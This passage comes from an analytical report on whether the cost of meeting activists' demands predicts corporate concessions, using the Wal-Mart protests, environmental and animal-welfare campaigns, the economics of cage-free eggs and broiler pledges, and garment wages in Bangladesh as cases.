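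Wal-Mart lost little money if it withdrew at the proposal stage. Ingram and colleagues put the cost of a proposal at about $150,000, mostly for studies of things like traffic and noise, whereas a Wal-Mart official spoke of investing more than $10 million in a community. The researchers argue that the company files proposals partly to find out where people will object. Their statistical model, based on the characteristics of each community, predicted only 192 of the 563 protests, and they take this as evidence that Wal-Mart could not have foreseen most of them either. If so, many targets learn the cost of refusing a campaign's demands only after the campaign has begun.

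Wal-Mart was more likely to persist against a protest when the proposed store was farther from one of its existing stores. Ingram and colleagues treat distance as a measure of profitability, presumably because a distant store takes fewer customers from the company's other shops. If so, Wal-Mart refused more often when conceding would have cost more. But Biggs and Andrews, describing the same research, say Wal-Mart more often opened stores in isolated areas despite protest because the protest was unlikely to spread. Distance may therefore indicate a high cost of conceding, a low cost of refusing, or both.

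### Environmental campaigns against companies

Eesley and Lenox (2006), in *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action*, compiled data on more than 600 actions by secondary stakeholders over environmental issues in the United States from 1971 to 2003. Secondary stakeholders are groups, such as environmental organisations, that have no contract with a company but try to influence it. Eesley and Lenox explain companies' responses by power, legitimacy and urgency, which they say depend on the combination of group, request and company. Cost is not one of the three factors, although a group presumably needs more power to win an expensive request.

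*What drives firm response to stakeholders?* (2014), a short research brief from the Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship, reports that companies have responded more to groups with greater financial assets and to requests on issues the public considers legitimate. It also lists the behaviour of other companies as an influence. These findings could hold whether the cost of conceding has a strong effect or none. Rich groups might win more because they can do more damage, or because they choose requests that companies can afford.

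Lenox and Eesley (2009), in *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets*, also examined which companies activists target. They derived predictions from a simple model and tested them on campaigns against American companies from 1988 to 2003. According to Sinha (2019), in *The Impact of NGO Campaigning on Firms' Stock Performance*, one of their findings was that activists pressed hardest on larger, more polluting companies with smaller capital reserves.

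This complicates the idea that activists simply target companies that can concede cheaply. A heavily polluting company may face a high total cleanup cost, but if it has never tried to reduce its pollution, its first reductions may be cheap. Any threat is also more frightening to a company with small reserves. Emissions data alone are not enough to distinguish a company with a large bill from one with easy improvements still to make.

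Hiatt, Grandy and Lee (2015), in *Organizational Responses to Public and Private Politics*, studied American oil and gas companies, whose main product is itself the problem, from 1982 to 2010. Protest alone mostly won symbolic gestures, such as press releases and membership in associations that addressed the climate movement's concerns. Companies tended to adopt new practices when activists testified before Congress, even though no federal climate law followed. Hiatt and colleagues explain the difference by the type of pressure, since protests are short-lived and a threatened law is not. They studied a single industry, where a full concession would have been very expensive, so the results do not show whether protest would have won more from companies with less to lose.

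### Cosmetics, medicines and modified crops

Monroe Friedman found that People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals' campaigns against animal testing succeeded with cosmetics companies but not with pharmaceutical companies. The organisation, cause and basic demand were the same in both industries. The different results could reflect either the cost of conceding or the public's power to boycott.

The cost of meeting that demand was much higher for drug companies than for cosmetics companies. American law did not require cosmetics companies to test on animals, and they could sell products made from ingredients already known to be safe. Drug companies generally needed animal data before regulators would let them try a new drug on people, so stopping the tests could have meant giving up most new products.

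But refusing was also less dangerous for a drug company, because patients can't switch medicines as easily as shoppers can switch lipsticks. A patient may have no alternative and often relies on a doctor's choice.

The campaign against genetically modified food poses the same problem. British supermarkets removed genetically modified ingredients from their own-brand products in 1998 and 1999, while Monsanto, which developed modified seeds, continued to sell them. A supermarket could ask its suppliers for different soya or maize, but Monsanto would have had to abandon a central part of its strategy. Supermarkets also sold directly to worried shoppers, who could switch to a rival that had removed the ingredients, whereas Monsanto sold to farmers and had few competitors. Biggs and Andrews cite work on this campaign by Rachel Schurman and William Munro, among others, to argue that companies'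 responses depend on the company and its market, including its ties to other companies.

In describing these contrasts, neither Baron and Diermeier nor Biggs and Andrews give a figure for what conceding would have cost. Such figures might show that the supermarkets' switch was more expensive than it looks, or that some drug companies could have given up a few tests cheaply. But they would not separate the effect of cost from that of exposure to boycotts. Doing so would require a case in which a well-known consumer brand faced an expensive demand, or an obscure supplier faced a cheap one.

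### Attempts to put a price on a demand

Few quantitative studies published since 2020 directly measure the cost of conceding, and more concern the damage campaigns do. In *The Leverage of Protest*, Banerjee and Case (2020) analysed protests against large American corporations from 2005 to 2009. They compared disruption to a company's market value, its media coverage and its reputation, and found that only market disruption helped protesters win concessions. This suggests that the cost of refusing is important, but it doesn't show whether the companies that gave in had been asked for less.

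Share prices can be used to estimate that damage. Sinha examined 7,729 campaign events against 405 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. On average, a company's share price fell by 0.1% relative to what market movements would predict, and by 0.26% if the issue was environmental. For a company worth $50 billion, these falls equal $50 million and $130 million. A share price also falls if investors expect the company to give in and spend money on the demand, so these amounts may include some of the cost of conceding as well as the cost of disruption. They are therefore an uncertain guide to the most that such a company would pay to end a campaign.

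Matsusaka, Ozbas and Yi (2021) come closer to estimating what the demand itself costs companies. Shareholders in American companies can propose policies for a vote at the annual meeting, and a company can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, for permission to exclude a proposal. Matsusaka and colleagues collected all 3,903 proposals that companies asked to exclude between 2007 and 2019. The commission agreed in 55% of cases and declined in 28%, and shareholders withdrew 14% before it decided. If the share price rises when the commission lets a company exclude a proposal, investors presumably expected the proposal to reduce the company's value.

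To estimate the cost of a concession from that price change, researchers also need to know how much the decision changed the chance that the company would adopt the policy. Suppose the commission's decision reduces that chance from 20% to zero, and the share price rises by 0.2%. Investors then appear to think the policy would cost 1% of the company's value. If the chance had started at 5%, the same price rise would imply a cost of 4%. The estimate also reflects investors' opinions, which may differ from what managers know about their own costs.

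Costs are easier to observe after a company has changed. Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma (2026), in *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing*, used pollution data for individual plants and chemicals to follow companies that shareholders had pressed on the environment. The companies reduced toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions, mostly by doing more to control pollution rather than by producing less. Their spending on pollution control rose, and their financial performance worsened. Campaigns can therefore win concessions that cost companies money. However, these costs may differ from what the companies expected when they decided to concede, and the costs of conceding cannot be observed for companies that refused.

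*Heterogeneous Stakeholder Pressure* (2026) uses shareholder proposals to study how varied and sometimes conflicting pressures from stakeholders affect the adoption of social and environmental policies. The literature lacks a study that estimates the cost of each demand in advance, includes the campaigns that activists decided against, and compares how often cheap and expensive demands succeeded.

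### Campaigns missing from the data

Activists do not choose their targets at random, for the reasons given in the formal models. Lunch counter sit-ins, for example, were more likely in cities with fewer segregationist voters and far less likely in the most oppressive states. Someone who only compared cities with and without sit-ins would therefore credit the protests with some successes that were easier to win anyway. Biggs and Andrews adjusted for the differences they could measure, but no adjustment can show how a campaign would have fared in rural Mississippi, where students judged it too dangerous to start one.

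Companies that give in quietly may also be missing from the data. After the razor maker Gillette received a shareholder proposal about environmental risk in 2003, it agreed to the request, and the shareholders withdrew the proposal before the annual meeting (McDonnell, King and Soule, *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, 2015). A researcher who counted only protests or votes would have missed this concession. Some of the withdrawn proposals in Matsusaka and colleagues' data may have ended the same way, although shareholders also withdraw proposals they expect to lose.

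A made-up example shows the effect these gaps can have. Suppose 100 companies could make a change cheaply and another 100 only at great expense. In the first group, 60 agree after a private letter. Activists campaign publicly against the other 40, and 20 of those concede. In the second group, 10 agree privately. Activists campaign against the 20 that look most promising, and 10 of those concede. The other 70 face no campaign and don't change.

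| | Change is cheap | Change is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 100 | 100 |
| Agree privately | 60 | 10 |
| Face a public campaign | 40 | 20 |
| Concede during the campaign | 20 | 10 |
| Success rate in the public record | 50% | 50% |
| Share of all companies that change | 80% | 20% |

Companies that could change cheaply were four times as likely to do so, but in the public record cost appears to make no difference. The record leaves out cheap concessions that were agreed privately. It also leaves out expensive failures, because activists are cautious about which companies they target. Both omissions make the cost of conceding look less important than it is.

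Companies with famous brands are often retailers or manufacturers that can meet a demand by changing suppliers, while their suppliers are less well known and would have to change their main business. Companies with vulnerable brands are therefore often the ones that can concede cheaply. If a study measures only one of these factors, its estimate will include the effect of the other. Sinha found that campaigns hurt share prices less at companies that sell closer to the final consumer. He suggests that these companies may be more likely to change their behaviour, though he did not identify the cause. If he is right, the reason could be the value of their brands, the low cost of switching suppliers, or both.

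Past campaigns also change companies. McDonnell and colleagues followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009 and found that those under frequent attack were more likely to set up a board committee on social responsibility or publish reports on the subject. Companies that did so became more receptive to later demands. Nike, after decades of criticism, granted all but two of the social proposals its shareholders submitted over twenty years. Researchers who began studying it late in that period would see it concede easily and might conclude that the demands cost little, when earlier campaigns had made the company more willing.

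## Eggs and chickens: what the pledges cost and how far they were kept

Economists have measured the cost of producing cage-free eggs, and their work can provide some of the figures that studies of past campaigns lacked. Most pledges also had deadlines, many of which have now passed.

### What a cage-free egg costs

The most detailed comparison is *Effects of housing system on the costs of commercial egg production* (Matthews and Sumner, 2015), which covers two flocks on one commercial farm, each divided among three kinds of house. The conventional house had small wire cages that held six hens each. The enriched house had larger cages for 60 hens each, with perches and nesting space. The aviary was a barn where hens moved about without cages. All the hens were the same breed, and the farm kept its accounts the same way for each house.

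| Cents per dozen eggs | Conventional cages | Enriched cages | Cage-free aviary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 42.5 | 41.7 | 43.6 |
| Young hens | 14.8 | 14.3 | 22.1 |
| Labour | 1.9 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Energy and other running costs | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Land, buildings and equipment | 5.8 | 12.0 | 16.2 |
| Total (differs slightly from the sum because of rounding) | 67.0 | 75.6 | 91.3 |

A dozen cage-free eggs cost 24 cents (36%) more than a conventional dozen, or about two cents more per egg. Feed, the largest expense, cost almost the same for both. Buildings and equipment account for 10 of the 24 cents, because an aviary holds fewer hens per dollar spent. Young hens added another 7 cents, because hens that will live in an aviary have to be raised in one. More aviary hens also died during the laying period, 13.3% compared with 4.8% in conventional cages. Most of the remaining difference was labour,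 since workers have to look for eggs laid on the floor.

Matthews and Sumner set annual capital costs (interest and depreciation) at 10% of the investment. At 5%, the other rate they consider, the gap falls to 19 cents, or 30%. The conventional house held about 200,000 hens and the aviary 50,000, so managers' time in the conventional house was spread over four times as many birds. A larger aviary would probably have had slightly lower costs per egg. The Coalition for a Sustainable Egg Supply paid for part of the research.

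Egg producers give a wider range of cost estimates. Caputo, Staples and colleagues (2023), in *Egg producer attitudes and expectations regarding the transition to cage-free production*, interviewed seven American producers and surveyed 29 in 2022. All seven said that cage-free housing needed at least twice as much capital, and some said it needed two or three times as much labour. The survey answers implied that costs would be 8% to 19% higher. The researchers regard this as a lower bound, because the interviews had pointed to much larger increases in capital and labour costs. The survey's increase was also smaller than the one in the farm's accounts, even though the participants were recruited through the producers' trade body, whose members might be expected to exaggerate.

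Other figures are lower than the farm's two cents. The Humane Society's figure of one cent an egg came from a 2005 study, and Tasting Table's *Chick-Fil-A Is Breaking Its Promise To Only Use Cage-Free Eggs By 2026* gives an average of 1.6 cents without a source. One to two cents is therefore a reasonable range for the years when most companies made their pledges. Adjusted for general inflation since the farm study, its two cents would be nearly three today.

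### Who pays it

The farmer pays first, by building the aviary. Producers told Caputo and colleagues that they would not build one on a retailer's pledge alone, because banks want to see a long-term contract with a customer. Such contracts often pass the cost on to the customer. On average, the producers sold 49% of their cage-free eggs at a price tied to feed or other production costs, compared with 29% of their conventional eggs. They also expected almost the same return on investment from cage-free housing (10.3%) as from conventional housing (10.6%), which suggests that they expected customers to cover the extra cost. But they expected revenue to rise by only 8%, the bottom of the range for cost increases, so their answers were not entirely consistent.

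Food companies then pass much of the cost to shoppers. Caputo and colleagues cite a prediction that California's ban on eggs from caged hens would cost the state's consumers $72 million a year and its retailers $23 million. The consumers' share would be about three-quarters of the combined cost, or less than $2 a year per Californian.

Bird flu has moved egg prices far more than cage-free production has. According to The Poultry Site's *US egg prices fall sharply as flock rebuilds after HPAI losses* (2026), a dozen large eggs averaged 68 cents wholesale in New York in April 2026, down from about $3.74 a year earlier. That fall is more than twelve times the farm study's gap between caged and cage-free eggs. A percentage premium can therefore mean little, because an extra 24 cents adds 36% to the price of a dozen eggs at 68 cents but only 6% at $3.74.

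During the shortage, some companies may have saved money by going cage-free. A company that paid its supplier's costs plus a margin was partly protected from the market prices its rivals paid for conventional eggs. According to Tasting Table, caged hens also made up about 75% of the birds lost to the disease in recent years, although only about 55% of hens lived in cages at the time.

The shortage has since become a glut, and farmers are again bearing some of the cost. Agri-Pulse's *Egg prices avoid past spikes with fewer HPAI cases* (2026) reports that retail prices fell from $5.90 to $2.50 a dozen while the cage-free flock grew by 16% in a year. By August 2026 cage-free hens made up almost 48% of the American egg market, according to Vesper, a market-data company. Relative to conventional prices, wholesale cage-free prices were often at least 25 cents lower than usual, although cage-free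 eggs cost at least 20% more to produce. Some farmers were packing cage-free eggs as conventional ones to recover part of their value. Farm Bureau, a farmers' organisation, estimates that farmers' share of each dollar shoppers spent on eggs of all kinds fell from 83 cents in 2025 to 38 cents in early 2026.

State bans also lower the cost of a pledge. Ten states have passed laws to end the use or sale of eggs from caged hens. Once such a law applies, every company selling eggs in that state has to buy cage-free ones, whether or not it has pledged to. A national pledge then costs a company only the premium on the eggs it sells in other states.

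Egg producers were willing to accept a costlier system if everyone had to use it. In 2011 the Humane Society and United Egg Producers, the main trade association, agreed to seek a national law requiring enriched cages. These cages raised costs by 13% on the farm that Matthews and Sumner studied. Open Philanthropy says the agreement collapsed in 2014 after Congress refused to pass the law. The pork and beef industries had lobbied against it, fearing it would set a precedent for them.

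### The bill for a food company

The percentage increase in a food company's purchasing costs is the share of its purchasing budget spent on eggs multiplied by the cage-free premium. If a company spends 2% of that budget on eggs and cage-free eggs cost 30% more, its purchasing costs rise by 0.6%. Companies rarely publish what they spend on eggs, but some publish how many they buy, which allows a more direct estimate.

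Shanker (2015), in *How the Humane Society convinced nearly 100 food companies*, reported that Aramark, the caterer, would buy 230 million eggs that year. McDonald's has said its American restaurants use about two billion a year. The figures for grocers and manufacturers are rough estimates for each industry as a whole. American farms should produce 7.8 billion dozen eggs in 2026, according to The Poultry Site, and the producers in Caputo and colleagues' survey sold about 60% of their eggs to grocers and 11% to manufacturers. The table assumes that every egg switches from caged to cage-free and that each costs two cents more. It compares the extra cost with sales of about $14 billion for Aramark, $36 billion for McDonald's American restaurants, $750 billion for grocers and $1 trillion for food manufacturers.

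| Buyer | Eggs a year | Extra cost a year | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aramark | 230 million | $4.6 million | 0.03% |
| McDonald's restaurants in the United States | 2 billion | $40 million | 0.1% |
| All American grocers | 56 billion | $1.1 billion | 0.15% |
| All American food manufacturers | 10 billion | $0.2 billion | 0.02% |

All four shares are well below 0.6%, partly because they are measured against sales, not purchases. Eggs at $2.50 a dozen would make up about 1.6% of grocers' sales, close to the 2% in the example, but 24 cents adds only about 10% to that retail price. Manufacturers also vary widely around their average, since a mayonnaise maker buys many eggs and most snack companies buy few.

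The cost looks larger when measured against profit. Aramark's $4.6 million was about 2% of its 2015 net profit. For McDonald's, $40 million was a little under 1% of worldwide profit, although franchisees run most of the restaurants and would pay most of the cost. A grocer with a 2% profit margin would lose about 7% of its profit if it could not raise prices.

Aramark's representative nevertheless called the premium "hefty". He may have been thinking only of the egg budget, which would rise by about a third. Few American hens were cage-free in 2015, so the company may also have had to pay more than the difference in production costs to secure a supply. But even at an extra five cents an egg, it would have paid only $11.5 million more, or 0.08% of sales. He also told Shanker that the company needed time because of limited capacity and the cost, and its pledge did allow some time.

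The figure of two cents an egg doesn't include what a grocer loses by acting alone. One large producer told Caputo and colleagues that egg sales had fallen significantly at stores that stopped selling conventional eggs. Shoppers who go to a competitor for cheaper eggs may buy the rest of their groceries there too. A restaurant risks less, because few diners choose where to have breakfast based on how the hens were kept. Making the same pledge alone therefore probably cost a supermarket more than it cost a burger chain.

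### Pledges made and kept

Between early 2015 and early 2017, campaigners secured pledges from more than 200 American companies, according to Open Philanthropy. They included the 25 largest grocers and 16 of the 20 largest fast food chains. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that the pledges would affect about 225 million hens, or 70% of the country's non-organic flock. Grocers faced a greater risk if they acted alone, but they signed anyway, perhaps because so many of them promised within a few months of each other and chose similar deadlines.

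Counts of the companies that have made pledges worldwide differ. Open Philanthropy's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025) gives more than 3,400, while the Open Wing Alliance (2026), a coalition of 84 animal protection groups, gives more than 2,750.

In January 2026, the Open Wing Alliance reported that companies had fulfilled 92% of cage-free pledges with deadlines of 2024 or earlier, up from 89% a year earlier (Sarfas, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*). This rate counts companies rather than eggs, so a small café chain matters as much as a supermarket group. It also excludes later pledges, more than 1,000 of which fell due in 2025 alone. Companies that expected an easy switch may have chosen the earlier deadlines.

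The share of hens living outside cages, a harder test, has risen from 10% to 46% in the United States and from 42% to 64% in Europe, according to Open Philanthropy's case study. Caputo and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75% of the American industry needed to be cage-free by January 2026 for companies to keep their promises. The producers they surveyed in 2022 expected only 51%, which was nearly right, as the share was almost 48% in August 2026. The United States has made a little under 60% of the increase that the pledges required. Some of that increase would have happened without the pledges, because of state bans and because some customers would buy organic eggs anyway. About 15% of cage-free hens were organic in July 2026, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA 2026).

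Companies' records vary widely. The table draws on The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026), Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*, Fox News' *Fast-food chain Chick-fil-A retreats from decade-old egg pledge*, LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026) and Tasting Table. Most of these sources are advocacy groups or rely on them.

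| Outcome | Companies |
|---|---|
| Completed the switch | Danone (2020), Hain Celestial (2021), Hershey (2022), McDonald's and Starbucks (by 2024), Campbell's (2025) |
| Missed the deadline or may miss it | Kroger (due 2025), Chick-fil-A (due 2026) |
| Removed the policy | Land O'Lakes, Flowers Foods, HP Hood |
| Narrowed or postponed a global pledge | Unilever, Kraft Heinz, Sodexo |

Sources sometimes disagree about whether a company has finished switching to cage-free eggs. Tasting Table lists Shake Shack and Carl's Jr. among the chains that use only cage-free eggs, but in January 2026 the Open Wing Alliance named Shake Shack and CKE Restaurants, which owns Carl's Jr., as companies that had not published proof that they had switched.

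How much a company spends on eggs does not predict these outcomes well. McDonald's has more egg on its menu than Chick-fil-A and finished first. Danone and HP Hood both sell mainly dairy products, but one completed the switch and the other deleted its promise. Chick-fil-A partly blames bird flu, but its competitors faced the same outbreak.

It is also unclear whether grocers' fear of losing shoppers has made them slower than other buyers. Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren’t cage-free* (2026) attributes the large number of eggs still coming from cages to grocery stores. But according to USDA's *Egg Markets Overview* (2026), only 40% of the eggs sent for processing in one week of July 2026 were cage-free, a lower share than in the flock as a whole. Food manufacturers buy many of those eggs, and their customers seldom know what kind of egg is in a product, so a manufacturer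 risks little whether it switches alone or does nothing.

How far companies have kept their pledges varies more by region than by product. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2% of its American hotels met its commitment in 2025 and none of those in Greater China did. Unilever reports 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but 7% in Asia and Oceania in 2023. It now says it will end its worldwide commitment. Kraft Heinz has kept its pledge for Europe and North America, and elsewhere will "monitor the availability and affordability" of cage-free eggs. Sodexo has given itself until as late as 2035 in countries where supply is still developing.

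These companies could be responding to cost, since cage-free eggs are harder to find in much of Asia, or equally to weaker pressure from campaigners and lawmakers there. Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs shops and restaurants in airports and stations, has partly made up for the shortage with credits, which let a company pay for cage-free production elsewhere when it cannot get the eggs. It announced in February 2026 that it had reached 100% cage-free worldwide, but in Asia only 62% of that came from cage-free eggs it had bought, and the rest came from credits.

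### Other reasons the campaigns won

The low cost of switching to cage-free eggs can't explain the timing of the pledges. The Humane Society was already citing a cost of a penny an egg, from a study published in 2005, but most large American companies did not promise to stop buying caged eggs until 2015 and 2016.

By then, according to Open Philanthropy, investigators had spent 15 years taking jobs on egg farms and filming the cages, and some of the footage had appeared on national television news. California voters approved a ballot measure against the cages in 2008, and in 2010 the state legislature extended the rules to all eggs sold there. Both took effect at the start of 2015. Students had also persuaded universities to go cage-free, which put pressure on their caterers, including Aramark. From 2012, more than 60 food companies had promised to stop buying pork from farms that kept sows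 in narrow crates, which meant that many had already accepted that campaigners could make such demands.

Some of these changes made refusing riskier, and others made conceding cheaper. Footage of a supplier's hens threatens a company's reputation. The early pledges from companies such as Whole Foods gave farmers a reason to build cage-free barns, so later companies could find suppliers more easily. California's law did both, because it forced producers to invest and showed every food company what other states might do. Low cost is therefore compatible with at least some of these explanations, since campaigners and legislators had helped to bring the cost down.

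Companies then came under pressure to follow their competitors. McDonald's pledged in September 2015, and Taco Bell, Wendy's and other chains followed within months. Campaigners targeted one kind of company at a time, starting with caterers and ending with supermarkets. Open Philanthropy made grants of $3 million to four groups at the start of 2016, and Kroger, Albertsons and Walmart gave in a few months later. Open Philanthropy admits that much or all of this success may have been inevitable once the first companies had signed.

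In September 2016 Aaron Ross of The Humane League told executives of Carrefour, one of France's two largest retailers, that protesters in chicken costumes would appear at its shops if it refused to go cage-free. The two sides could not agree on a deadline, but Carrefour made the pledge a few months later. The other leading French retailers then did the same, according to Open Philanthropy. Ross says that the alliance obtained the overwhelming majority of its commitments by negotiation, without a public campaign.

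Laws may also explain some of the pledges. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* points out that a rise in corporate commitments does not prove that campaigners caused it, because the European Union and several American states were restricting cages over the same years. A company that expects its largest markets to ban cages soon gives up little by pledging to go cage-free.

### How much to ask for

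Campaigners can make a demand cheaper to meet by splitting it into steps. Before 2015 the Humane Society often accepted a small share of a company's eggs as a first step. Sonic, a chain of drive-in restaurants, set a goal of 5% cage-free eggs by 2015, and the society's representatives came to a shareholder meeting to thank it. Dunkin' Donuts promised 5%, later raised that to 10%, and agreed to study whether it could reach 100%. These small orders cost almost nothing, and they let suppliers learn how to run a cage-free barn before anyone depended on its eggs.

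*Corporate Campaigns*, an analysis written for animal advocates, covers how much to demand of a company. Like Baron and Diermeier, it argues that a company should be willing to spend up to the damage it expects from a campaign. Advocates could therefore rank the improvements they want by how much each helps animals per dollar it costs the company, then add them to the demand in that order until the total cost reaches the expected damage.

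The analysis compares the cost of moving American hens out of cages, about $6 billion, with the damage that campaigns could do. Studies suggest that scandals and exposés reduce a company's value by 1% to 5%. For a $750 billion grocery industry, that would be a loss of $7.5 billion to $37.5 billion, so the cage-free demand looks affordable.

The comparison is weaker than it appears. The $750 billion seems to be a year's grocery sales, and many grocers are worth much less than their annual sales. The 1% to 5% comes from scandals large enough to attract researchers' attention, as the analysis acknowledges. Sinha found much smaller average falls, 0.1% overall and 0.26% for environmental issues. Applied to the same $750 billion, those would give between $0.75 billion and about $2 billion, less than the cost of the change. Farmers also make most of the $6 billion investment, while a campaign damages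 the retailer, so no single company compares the two sums. And if a campaign sends one supermarket's customers to another, the industry loses very little.

The analysis warns against relying on precise estimates, and its other advice may be more useful. A demand that the public understands and accepts is easier to win, which favours a single request over a list. A company also has to be able to comply. According to the analysis, a campaign ten years earlier to stop hatcheries from killing male chicks would have been futile because no working alternative existed.

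### The same campaigners ask about chickens

The next demand after cage-free eggs, the Better Chicken Commitment, was more complicated and more expensive. It covers broilers, the chickens raised for meat. Companies that sign it promise to buy only slower-growing breeds, because birds bred to grow quickly often suffer from lameness and heart problems. The birds must also have more space (no more than 30 kilograms of chicken per square metre in the European version), brighter light, perches and things to peck at. Slaughterhouses must stun them without first hanging them upside down. Independent auditors check that suppliers comply.

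Slower-growing birds eat more feed for each kilogram of meat, and giving them more room means fewer birds in each barn. The consultancy ADAS estimated in 2024 that the European version of the pledge would raise the cost of chicken meat by 37.5% per kilogram. It did the work for AVEC, which represents Europe's poultry processors and has an interest in a high figure. In 2019, the economist Jayson Lusk and two colleagues estimated that slower-growing breeds alone would raise the cost by 11% to 25% per pound.

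The higher estimate is almost the same as the 36% that Matthews and Sumner found for eggs. A much bigger difference between the two demands is how much of each product companies buy.

| Company's purchases | Share of purchases | Price increase | Increase in purchasing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs, in the earlier example | 2% | 30% | 0.6% |
| Chicken, for a café chain | 5% | 11% to 37.5% | 0.6% to 1.9% |
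| Chicken, for a fried chicken chain | 40% | 11% to 37.5% | 4.4% to 15% |

The shares in the table are illustrative, but the order of magnitude is probably right. According to Shanker, the average American was expected to eat about 258 eggs in 2015, so two cents an egg comes to roughly $5 a year. The same person eats about 100 pounds of chicken a year. If chicken costs food companies $1 a pound, an increase of 11% to 37.5% adds between $11 and $38.

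If cost decides whether companies concede, the chicken demand should win fewer pledges than the egg demand, and it has. By 2024 the Open Wing Alliance and its members had secured more than 2,500 cage-free commitments and more than 600 broiler commitments. Open Philanthropy calls the broiler work "still a work in progress" and says it has gone more slowly than activists had hoped.

The share of birds that have benefited is also smaller. More than 230 million European broilers met the standard in 2024, but the European Union alone raises over six billion a year, so the share is below 4%. Most of the pledges were not due until 2026, and farms may have been waiting for firm orders, as egg producers did. Even so, few companies can have made the whole change well before their deadlines.

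Many of the same groups used the same methods on the same kinds of company in both campaigns, so the comparison holds a good deal constant, but the two demands differed in more than cost. Campaigners had worked on cage-free eggs for decades before they asked for pledges. By then, Europe required labels showing how hens lived, and some farmers were already producing cage-free eggs. Broiler campaigners had much less of this to build on. They also asked for several changes at once, which are harder to explain on a placard than a cage, and they had had less time to collect signatures.

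The record on eggs in Asia gives some idea of how much these other differences matter. Campaigners there also ask for cage-free eggs, and eggs are also a small part of most companies' purchases, but many Asian markets lack the supply, the laws and the years of campaigning. Several companies that completed the switch in America or Europe have barely started it in Asia, and a few have given up. A demand that looks cheap in one place can evidently stall in another without this preparation, so broiler campaigns would probably have progressed more slowly than egg campaigns even if the chicken had cost no more. The comparison is imperfect because scarce supply also makes cage-free eggs more expensive.

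Cost seems to explain more about which parts of the chicken demand companies accept. In 2023 the British supermarket Sainsbury's gave the chickens for its own-brand fresh range 20% more space, but it did not adopt the slower-growing breeds that the full commitment requires. A company watching its costs might well make that choice, while one that objected to being told what to do, or found the list of demands confusing, would have had little reason to.

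## Clothing factories: the cost of safety and of higher wages

Farmers who sell cage-free eggs often have long-term contracts that pass the extra cost on to their customers. Clothing factories are in a weaker position. Most big brands own no factories and order finished clothes from independent suppliers, many of them in Bangladesh, where several factories may compete for the same order. A brand that gives in to campaigners promises changes that its suppliers have to carry out, and its costs depend on whether it or the suppliers pay for them.

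### Where the price of a shirt goes

*A Living Wage in Australia's Clothing Supply Chain* (2017), a Deloitte Access Economics report for the charity Oxfam Australia, breaks down the average price of clothes in Australian shops. The last column applies the report's percentages to a shirt that sells for 25 Australian dollars.

| Part of the price | Share | On a A$25 shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | 23% | $5.75 |
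| Factory wages | 4% | $1.00 |
| Factory overheads | 4% | $1.00 |
| Factory profit | 2% | $0.50 |
| Freight and tariffs | 3% | $0.75 |
| Wholesaler | 10% | $2.50 |
| Retailer | 45% | $11.25 |
| Sales tax | 9% | $2.25 |

Most of the retailer's share pays for things like shop staff and rent. The retailer's profit is only 3% of the price, and the wholesaler's is 2%.

A living wage is enough to give a worker's family a decent standard of living. Deloitte Access Economics estimated that the factories supplying Australia would have to raise wages by an average of 13% to pay it. That would add 15 cents to the cost of making the shirt. The shelf price would rise by 21 cents, or about 1%, after each company added its usual percentage of profit and governments took their taxes. Shoppers would therefore pay about $1.40 for each extra dollar in wages. If wholesalers and retailers raised their whole mark-up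 in proportion, and not just their profit, shoppers would pay about three dollars for each extra dollar in wages, and the shirt's price would rise by 45 cents.

The 13% is an average over very different countries. China supplied almost two-thirds of Australia's clothing imports, and its factory wages were already 79% above a living wage by the study's estimate. In Bangladesh, wages would have had to rise by 76% to reach a living wage. But wages make up only about 2% of the price of a Bangladeshi garment, so even that rise would add about 2% to the retail price.

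### What a pay rise takes from the factory

*Squeezed Dry* (Hachfeld and Eckerlein, 2026), a report for the Swiss campaign group Public Eye, gives a typical cost sheet for a basic cotton T-shirt that a Bangladeshi factory sells for $2.00. Materials cost $1.30, wages 24 cents, energy and overheads 30 cents, and finance, commissions and taxes 10 cents, which leaves a profit of six cents. Nine Bangladeshi managers and merchandisers, the people who negotiate prices with buyers, reviewed the sheet and generally thought the breakdown was accurate, although most of them do not work out labour costs separately.

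The next table uses this cost sheet, Deloitte's multiplier of 1.4 and an assumed selling price of $6 per shirt, at which wages would make up 4% of the total.

| Rise in wages | Extra cost per shirt | Added to the shelf price | Share of the factory's profit, if the buyer pays no more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 cents | 3 cents (0.6%) | 40% |
| 25% | 6 cents | 8 cents (1.4%) | 100% |
| 50% | 12 cents | 17 cents (2.8%) | 200% |
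| 200% | 48 cents | 67 cents (11%) | 800% |

A 25% pay rise would cost a shopper eight cents if it were passed on, but it would wipe out the factory's profit if the company buying the shirts refused to pay more. If the shirt sold for $12, the percentages in the third column would halve, but those in the last column would stay the same.

The bottom row shows the pay increase that Hachfeld and Eckerlein assume a living wage would require. It is much larger than Deloitte's 76%, partly because Deloitte started from average pay, including overtime, about ten years earlier. Bangladesh's legal minimum is now 12,500 taka a month (about $105). Recent estimates of a living wage for one worker range from 30,459 to 53,829 taka a month, or 2.4 to 4.3 times the minimum.

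Buyers seem to have paid little of the cost of past wage increases. Hachfeld and Eckerlein compared Bangladesh's minimum wage with the price of the T-shirts it exports to the European Union. The increases of 2006, 2019 and 2024, some of them around 50%, had no noticeable effect on the price. A modest price rise followed the 2014 increase but disappeared within a year. Export prices did rise when cotton became more expensive. Some brands dispute this, though none of them supplied its own prices. Primark says it worked with suppliers to adjust prices after the last increase, H&M says it keeps labour costs out of price negotiations, and Inditex, which owns Zara, calls the analysis incomplete.

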